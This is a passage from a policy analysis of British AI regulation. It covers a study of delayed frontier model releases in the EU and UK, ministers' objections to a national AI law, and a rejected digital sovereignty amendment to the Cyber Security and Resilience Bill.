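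A developer also doesn't need servers in the UK to reach British users. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and back, which hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer. Some hospitals and public bodies may insist on keeping data in the UK, and those contracts would give a developer a reason to stay, but it could still serve everyone else from abroad.

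Ministers would have more influence if they acted through British customers, using the vendor-related directions that the government proposed in August. A developer that lost every British hospital and power company as a customer would lose money wherever its servers were. This pressure would work only if Britain could manage without the product and the developer cared enough about British sales to change a model it sells everywhere.

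### Delayed and withheld releases

A developer can also respond to regulation by releasing a model late in Britain, or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from a research organisation called the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how often this happens. The researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each release with the one in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

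They found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. The delays rarely affected the best models. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it held that position, although European developers could build on the model at once.

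The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a lack of language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) also reports their caution that enforcement of the Act could create barriers later. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

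The method is better at counting delays than at explaining them. Outsiders see only the reasons a company gives for holding a model back, and a company whose product wasn't ready may prefer to blame a regulator. The comparison between Britain and the EU is more informative, because their data protection laws are broadly similar. The researchers think the EU's higher figure probably reflects tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If so, a British regulator could reduce delays by explaining early what it expects, without weakening the rules.

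Smith cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulation is already delaying British access to frontier models. That was true of some earlier releases, but the researchers found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld from Britain or the EU in the first five months of 2026. The figures also have very little relevance to the Bill. Companies hold back a model to avoid rules that apply when they offer it to the public, whereas a company that owns a data centre in Slough would have the same duties there whether or not it released its latest model in Britain. The figures are more relevant to proposals such as licensing AI products before release.

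The same study suggests that US national-security policy may now be a greater barrier than European regulation. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model, along with a version of Mythos that it had offered to selected organisations. Onwurah cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreign nationals to show MPs how a decision in another country could disrupt British plans. For now, the US government can cut off British users' access to a model faster than British ministers can make its developer change it.

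### Why ministers do not want a national AI law

In his BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave reasons besides the fear of losing access to the newest models. He said no country could pass a law to regulate frontier AI on its own, and that much of the race to build AI is between the United States and China. He thought having rules but nobody to regulate would be as bad as having every company and no rules. Constantin reports that he also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty. Corbett (2026) quotes him in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

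Officials also worry that a new regulator could lead to the AI Security Institute losing its early access to American tools, according to a Guardian report that Constantin repeats. This shows how weak the government's position is. Narayan does not want to rely solely on AI companies' own assessments, but the institute needs those companies' permission to check them.

The fear of losing access is a good argument against licensing, but a weaker one against a duty to report. A developer is unlikely to give up British customers to avoid reporting a serious incident, particularly when California already requires such reports and New York soon will. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right that Parliament has the legal power, but whether a company would accept the terms depends on how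 much they cost it and how much it earns in Britain.

### The digital sovereignty amendment

Some MPs wanted the Bill to deal directly with Britain's dependence on foreign technology. In committee on 24 February, the Liberal Democrat Freddie van Mierlo proposed a statement on foreign interference in critical systems and steps to assess whether Britain needed a digital sovereignty strategy (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026). By June, the proposal had become a duty to publish the strategy itself within 12 months of the Bill becoming law.

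The strategy would have covered hardware, software, supply chains and government purchasing. It would have had to explain how ministers planned to build domestic capacity, and commit them to prioritising British technology in regulated organisations' systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026) reported that the strategy's supporters saw reliance on overseas suppliers as a risk to national security and the economy. In the debate, Victoria Collins, another Liberal Democrat, said that most of central government's cloud computing came from two American companies.

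When an MP asked Collins what a strategy could do about the prevalence of Taiwanese chips, she answered that the government needed to decide its priorities. That is reasonable, but deciding priorities doesn't create a British alternative to those chips. Advanced AI has the same problem. Britain has no developer of leading general-purpose models, as Smith points out, so a hospital told to prefer British technology might have nothing suitable to buy.

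MPs rejected the amendment in June. A strategy would not have given ministers any new power over a foreign developer, but it could have helped them judge where they could safely use the powers they had. Onwurah said she had spent seven years asking how much the government depends on Amazon and Microsoft, and that nobody tracks the figure across departments. Before ordering essential services to drop an American supplier, a minister would need to know which of them could keep running without it.
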